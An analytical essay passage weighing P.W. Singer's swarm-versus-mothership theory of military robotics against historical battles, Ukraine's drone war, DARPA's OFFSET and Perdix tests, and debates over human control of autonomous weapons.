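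Edwards recorded how each swarm was commanded, which allows a rough test of Singer's idea. The eleven swarms with decentralized command won seven times, and the other twelve also won seven times. If one of the decentralized swarms' wins had been a loss, they would have had the lower win rate. Information seems to have mattered far more. Swarms that knew more than their enemies about the forces' positions won 13 of 16 cases, while swarms without that advantage lost six of seven, though Edwards made these judgments knowing who had won.

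Singer's first example is the horse archers, but Edwards found no decentralized command in any of their ten battles. The archers usually arrived in one body and then split up to surround the enemy, guided by flags, hand signals and mounted messengers. The Mongols came closest to what Singer describes. When they invaded Hungary in 1241, columns of up to 10,000 men advanced on a front 600 miles wide. The column that met the main enemy force held it or fell back while the others converged, much as PRAWNs would.

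But the Mongols had generals. Batu commanded the invasion and Subotai planned it. At the Sajo River, Subotai led three columns across upstream at night to come up behind the Hungarians while Batu attacked over the bridge. The Mongols also often pretended to flee and then turned on their pursuers. It is hard to see how thousands of riders could have fled and turned back at the right time if each had followed only a few local rules.

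During the Second World War, Germany's U-boat headquarters ashore used radio to spread submarines across the Atlantic and to bring others in when one found a convoy. No officer commanded the resulting wolfpack at sea, and each captain decided how to attack. Edwards counts the captains as autonomous insofar as they were not communicating with each other. In Singer's swarm, by contrast, communication among the members replaces the central controller. The wolfpack assembled through a central headquarters, like the robots around a mothership, and became decentralized only once the attack began.

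Urban insurgents are the better precedent. In Grozny, Chechen fighters formed small teams with a grenade launcher, a machine gun and a sniper. Five or six teams would head for the sound of Russian engines and fire together at the same vehicle. In Mogadishu, militiamen followed gunfire, burning tires and the smoke from crashed helicopters. The officer who probably directed the battle controlled many of the squads but not all. These fighters did almost exactly what Napoleon's maxim about marching to the sound of the guns describes, and Singer applies the same maxim to his robots.

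They could do it with few radios because they were at home, where they knew the streets and residents hid them and pointed out the enemy. Edwards considers such dispersed swarms defensive in the campaign as a whole, since they let an invader in and then close around him. Robots sent to a foreign coast would have to replace that local knowledge with sensors and communications.

Singer's history therefore gives good support to attacking from several directions, but much less to leaving control with the individual units. Even the first lesson may not fully apply to robots. Edwards excluded them because he thought war was about people and the control of fear. He found that surrounded soldiers often broke before the enemy had physically destroyed them. Robots could still frighten human defenders in this way, but they would have to destroy other robots to defeat them.

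### Swarms for the offense

Current advocates mostly want swarms for attack. In *The Art of Swarming*, an October report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen (2026) argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces, and that drone swarms can make offensives viable again. Jensen considers how US forces might use them in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea.

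In *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative*, Jensen (2023) calls himself a "shameless swarming enthusiast" and describes a decade of work on swarming that included modeling horse archers in wargames. He also looked for ways to make an enemy fire million-dollar missiles at drones and decoys costing thousands. This is a strong argument for cheap drones, but it does not require them to coordinate themselves, because a headquarters could choose every target and still impose the same costs.

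Jensen's argument for the offense depends on commanders pairing the swarm with a clear operational concept. They would have to decide beforehand what the attack is for and how it fits into the wider campaign. Much of the planning would therefore stay centralized, even if the drones work out the details among themselves. Benson found in 2018 that the US military had yet to develop the theory, operational concepts and tactics it would need to use swarms. Singer had made a similar complaint nine years earlier.

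Bolen's *Achtung Swarm* proposes a "swarm maneuver group" that would use large numbers of fast unmanned vehicles to strike deep into enemy territory and break up the defenses that keep American forces out of a region. Other forces would then enter through the gaps. This plan too needs at least some central direction, because someone above the group has to choose which defenses to attack and coordinate the timing with the troops waiting to follow. The vehicles could still decide among themselves which one attacks which radar.

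The UK's Defence Investment Plan also promises "AI-enabled swarms," and RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes swarms as the software and hardware that let one operator control several machines. Such a group is a swarm in Singer's sense if the machines coordinate with one another after the operator gives them a task, but not if they wait for the operator to direct each one.

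## Who decides: the dispute over control and the evidence since 2009

Singer calls swarms the opposite of motherships, which centralize control and disperse firepower. He pictures a fleet of motherships on a map as a set of hubs with spokes, and a commander could move the hubs around like checkers. A swarm would look more like a mesh, in which each robot is linked to every other, directly or through its neighbors.

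Suppose a force has ten robots. A hub needs ten links, one from the mothership to each robot. An enemy who breaks one link cuts off one robot, but sinking the mothership leaves all ten without direction. A mesh needs at least nine links to connect all ten robots. It has 45 if every robot links directly to every other (10 × 9 ÷ 2, since each link serves two robots).

The nine-link mesh is no sturdier than the hub. Cutting any link splits the group, and if all nine links meet at one robot, that robot is a hub. In a full mesh of 45 links, an enemy would have to cut nine to isolate a single robot. But the links in a full mesh increase roughly with the square of the number of robots. For 100 robots, a hub needs 100 links and a full mesh needs 4,950, so a large swarm would probably have to use a number in between.

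These diagrams show which machines can communicate, not who decides. One officer could, for example, send orders to every robot through a mesh. Whether to centralize control and whether to concentrate firepower are also separate choices. A mothership's operators can send all ten robots against one ship, which centralizes control and concentrates firepower. A swarm of ten that allows only one robot per target would attack ten targets with no central controller. Singer's two doctrines cover two of the four combinations, and a force could switch between them during a battle.

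A mothership can also launch a swarm. In October 2016, three crewed F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones at China Lake in California. According to the Department of Defense, the drones had no leader, made decisions collectively and could adjust when others joined or left. Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs* describes them flying in a line, a horseshoe and a circle. Operators called "plays," like a sports coach, and the drones worked out how to run them, according to a Pentagon fact sheet quoted in Stars and Stripes. The test showed that cheap drones could survive ejection from a fast jet and then organize themselves. The drones did not attack anything, so the test is weak evidence about how a swarm would fight.

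Singer expected some mixing of this kind. Armies eventually got the most from tanks by combining them with other arms, and he suggests that commanders might let a swarm search by itself and intervene where it starts to cluster. A cluster shows where the fighting is, so a commander with little time can focus there. That moment may also be the last chance to stop robots converging on a decoy or a school bus. But the commander would need a working link where the enemy has most reason to jam it, possibly seconds before the robots fire.

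### Scharre's four kinds of control

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replaced Singer's pair with a range. His 2015 essay for War on the Rocks, *Commanding the Swarm*, which shares its title with the 2026 blog post on carrier drones, sets out four ways to control a group of robots. If ten robots have just found a tank, they might work like this:

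- Centralized control: all ten report to one planner, which gives each of them a task.
- Hierarchical control: the planner instructs two squad leaders, and each leader directs its own robots.
- Coordination by consensus: the robots vote or hold an auction. Each might bid according to its distance from the tank, and the nearest four would attack.
- Emergent coordination: each robot reacts to what the others are doing, as birds in a flock do.

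Scharre calls all four groups swarms, so he uses the word more broadly than Singer. His central planner can also be a computer program, so the term covers an uncrewed carrier that directs its own drones.

A central planner can find a good plan quickly, but it needs a lot of bandwidth, and its detailed orders may be out of date by the time the robots carry them out. An auction needs less bandwidth. Robots that coordinate only by watching one another need no radio, so an enemy can't jam their communications. But they may take several attempts to find the best solution, and their commander will have trouble predicting them. Scharre would like a swarm that can switch methods, using central planning when the links are good and local decisions when they are not. He also suggests different methods for different levels. The robots could work out tactics by reacting to one another, a central program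 could move the squads, and people could decide when to attack.

Scharre's range improves on Singer's comparison, because most real systems centralize some decisions and delegate others. With Perdix, for example, people picked the play and the drones picked their positions. But the range also makes the argument harder to settle, because almost any result in the field will fit somewhere on it.

### Whether central control survives jamming

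Singer identified the weak point of central control in *In the Loop?* (2009), an essay for Brookings. If robots fire only when a remote operator authorizes it, an enemy can stop them by disrupting their communications. Officers said they disliked taking people out of the loop, but thought there had to be an exception for a robot that had lost contact. Singer expected such exceptions to accumulate until the rule requiring human authorization meant little.

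The war in Ukraine has made that exception routine. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the retired general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, describes operators who launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes. Both sides' machines increasingly fall back on onboard programs until the link returns or the mission ends. Singer's *The AI revolution is already here* (2024), written for Defense One, describes a drone that goes further, the Ukrainian Saker Scout, a quadcopter designed to find and attack 64 types of Russian military object by itself where jamming stops other drones from working.

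Even so, after four years of heavy jamming, people still fly nearly all the drones by remote control. In March 2026, Petraeus and Flanagan put the number of drones with AI-assisted targeting in the thousands, among millions that people control remotely. If 5,000 of the 3.5 million drones that Ukraine assembled in 2025 had such targeting, for instance, they would be about one in 700. Petraeus and Flanagan expect this to change soon.

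One reason is that armies have found ways to protect the link. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Careful planning also helps. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first offensive operation to use only unmanned systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defenders, while drones watched and bombed from above. Pilots in separate places controlled all of them, and the Ukrainians lost none to jamming. Infantry later took the ground and still held it in March 2026. This was one well-prepared attack, so it does not show that remote control would work as well across a whole front.

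Jamming is a good argument for autonomy but a weaker one for swarms. Drones in a swarm, unlike a Saker Scout operating alone, have to coordinate with each other, and if they do so by radio, an enemy can jam those signals too.

Ukrainian swarm software deals with this by communicating very little. The best-known program comes from the company Swarmer. In missions made public by September 2025, it usually ran three drones at a time, and sometimes as many as eight. People define the targets and authorize the attack. The drones navigate independently, keep clear of one another, and decide when each will strike. The operator can be limited to one transmission a minute. One Ukrainian unit had used the software more than 100 times, which shows that soldiers found it useful enough to keep using, but doesn't show how it compares with three good pilots.

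### Whether commanders will give up decisions

A swarm needs a commander who is willing to leave it alone, and Singer had reason to doubt that the US military had many such commanders. In *Tactical Generals* (2009), he describes a four-star general who watched video from a Predator drone for two hours, decided that a compound was a legitimate target, and chose the size of the bomb. During one battle in Iraq, four generals told the same battalion commander where to put his units. In Afghanistan, three senior commanders gave orders to the same Marine officer. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize just the road outside it, and the third only to patrol within five miles of his base.

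Singer found that better communication links led generals to intervene more, although enthusiasts for military networks had predicted that the links would let junior officers take more initiative. He also found that the generals often overestimated what they could see. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks saw several American units alone on his digital map and reprimanded the commander of his land forces because the units seemed idle. They were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups of Iraqi fighters too small to appear on the map.

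The general with the Predator video had a reasonable case, since he would have to answer for any civilians the strike killed. Singer replies that meanwhile nobody was doing the general's job. He recommends "enlightened control," in which generals set the objective and leave the method to people closer to the action, as the Prussians did in the nineteenth century. Commanding a swarm would require much the same restraint. Singer's blended model could make that restraint harder, because it encourages commanders to intervene at the point of contact, as tactical generals already like to do.

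Large numbers of robots might force commanders to delegate. Singer cites research from the 2000s in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 percent when they controlled two drones instead of one. At that rate, one person could not control each robot in a swarm individually.

OFFSET, a DARPA program begun in 2017, tried having the operator direct a group of robots as a whole. Its final experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, used more than 300 air and ground robots in total, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator ran 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, and another ran 174 robots. The operators assigned tactics, such as patrolling an area, and the software turned these into actions for each robot. An engineer on one team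 told Popular Science that the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals." In roughly 20 minutes, the other team's swarm found about 600 items that DARPA had created for the exercise. Oregon State University reported that one person could supervise more than 100 robots without an undue workload.

This is good evidence that the old limit applied to steering robots individually, not to supervising a group. But "one operator" is a little misleading. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper from one of the OFFSET teams, describes a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, and a field officer with support staff. The commander set objectives and changed the plan during the mission, but did not command the swarm directly. The mission was also reconnaissance in a mock town, and a commander who lets robots choose which building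 to search might still refuse to let them choose whom to kill.

There is little combat evidence on that point. In May 2021, Israel reportedly used a swarm of small drones in Gaza to find and attack Hamas fighters, probably the first use of a swarm in war. The Israeli military did not disclose how many drones flew together or which decisions were automated, so they may have been a swarm in Singer's sense or several drones under one operator.

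### What a person in the loop is responsible for

When the Pentagon announced the Perdix test, William Roper, who ran the office behind it, stressed that humans would always be in the loop. Singer had argued almost eight years earlier that this phrase often described very little control. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis defense system was in the mode that gave the computer the least autonomy, but the computer had marked the airliner as a probable enemy fighter. The aircraft's course, speed and radio signal showed that it was civilian, yet none of the 18 people on the command crew challenged the computer, and they authorized it to fire.

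In another Aegis mode, the crew's role resembles the swarm commander's. The crew sets priorities, such as destroying bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. The Navy introduced Aegis in the 1980s, so American officers had accepted this kind of delegation long before Singer wrote, at least for defending a ship with little time to think.

Singer thinks people remain responsible for what they delegate to machines. In a 2024 interview with the Asahi Shimbun, which New America excerpted, he says that AI raises a new moral question, "machine permissibility," or what people should allow a machine to do. In his Defense One essay the following month, he writes that a human is ultimately behind every key decision. His main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that ranked people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas. People, not the software, chose to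 tolerate a reported 10 percent error rate and decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable.

That works well for Lavender, because officers set those limits in advance and could have set different ones. It is harder to apply to a swarm whose members react to one another in unpredicted ways. Singer acknowledges this when he writes that neither an AI system nor its operator may be able to explain a decision. A commander can still be responsible for releasing a swarm without knowing what it will do, much as a general is responsible for shelling a town without knowing where each shell will land. In that case, the important decision comes before the launch, and intervening later matters less than Singer's blended model suggests.

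Petraeus and Flanagan come to a similar view. They want commanders to specify beforehand what the machines may and may not do and how they should respond to unexpected events. A commander might let them attack any armored vehicle in a certain corridor, but require human confirmation within 500 meters of a school or hospital. If the enemy jams the communications link, nobody can give that confirmation, so the machines must either hold fire, which would protect a tank parked beside a school, or attack without confirmation, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

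Fear of losing may push armies toward the second choice. According to New America's *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (2016), the New York Times asked that year whether limits on autonomous weapons would hold against an equally strong enemy, and Singer suggested a parallel with submarine warfare. The United States entered the First World War partly because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor it ordered its own submarines to do the same to Japanese ships.

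### Whether cost and numbers matter more

By December 2025, Singer was writing more about how many drones an army can afford than about who controls them. In *The awful arithmetic of our wars*, written for Defense One, he argues that the United States spends far more than its enemies to get the same effect. When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace that September, NATO shot down four of them with missiles that cost $1.6 million each. Drones of that type can cost as little as $10,000. The Navy reportedly fired 220 interceptors against the Houthis in Yemen, which comes to about $750 million at the prices Singer gives. The US Army planned to buy 50,000 drones the following year, 1.25 percent of the number Ukraine was on pace to use in 2025.

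Comparing the price of a $2 million missile with that of the drone it hits leaves out the value of the destroyer the missile may save. Singer also compares the $40 billion purchase price of a fleet in the Caribbean with the income of the smugglers it was hunting, although he acknowledges that the ships will serve for many years afterward. His point about supply is stronger, because an enemy that can build drones faster than the United States can build interceptors will eventually get through, whatever each side is protecting.

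This argument does not depend on how the drones are controlled. Ukraine was launching an estimated 200,000 remotely controlled drones a month in early 2026, an average of fewer than 280 an hour along the whole front. Pilots can fly that many one after another. Swarm software becomes important when an army wants to launch hundreds at once or has more drones than its pilots can fly.

The Pentagon's Replicator initiative promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 and delivered hundreds. Petraeus and Flanagan fault it for buying hardware without working out how groups of autonomous machines would fight, so the initiative offers little evidence about which kind of control works. The White House then asked for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in fiscal 2027, roughly 240 times as much as the year before, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026). Petraeus and Flanagan warned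 that the money could be wasted without doctrine to match.

They believe that the advantage will go to whoever first develops the concepts for using autonomous systems, though the winner will still need plenty of machines. In March 2026 the US military had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and had not told any major command to write one. Ukraine's experience does not quite support their view that the concepts must come first. By their own account, Ukraine adapted quickly because engineers worked beside combat units and updated the drones' software every two weeks. The Ukrainians had many drones to experiment with and developed their methods while using them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the Pentagon work more like this, by putting more technical talent among the troops, tolerating more risk, and quickly dropping whatever fails.

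The drones that do most of the fighting in Ukraine fit neither of Singer's models. Each drone has a link to its controller, as it would under a mothership, but each controller is a separate pilot. If an enemy kills one pilot, only that pilot's drone stops. Singer valued this resilience in the swarm, but these drones have little autonomy and may not communicate with one another at all. In the Kharkiv attack, the pilots coordinated by watching shared video and timing their actions by hand. The pilots were arguably the ones swarming, much like the Chechen teams who converged on Russian vehicles in Grozny.
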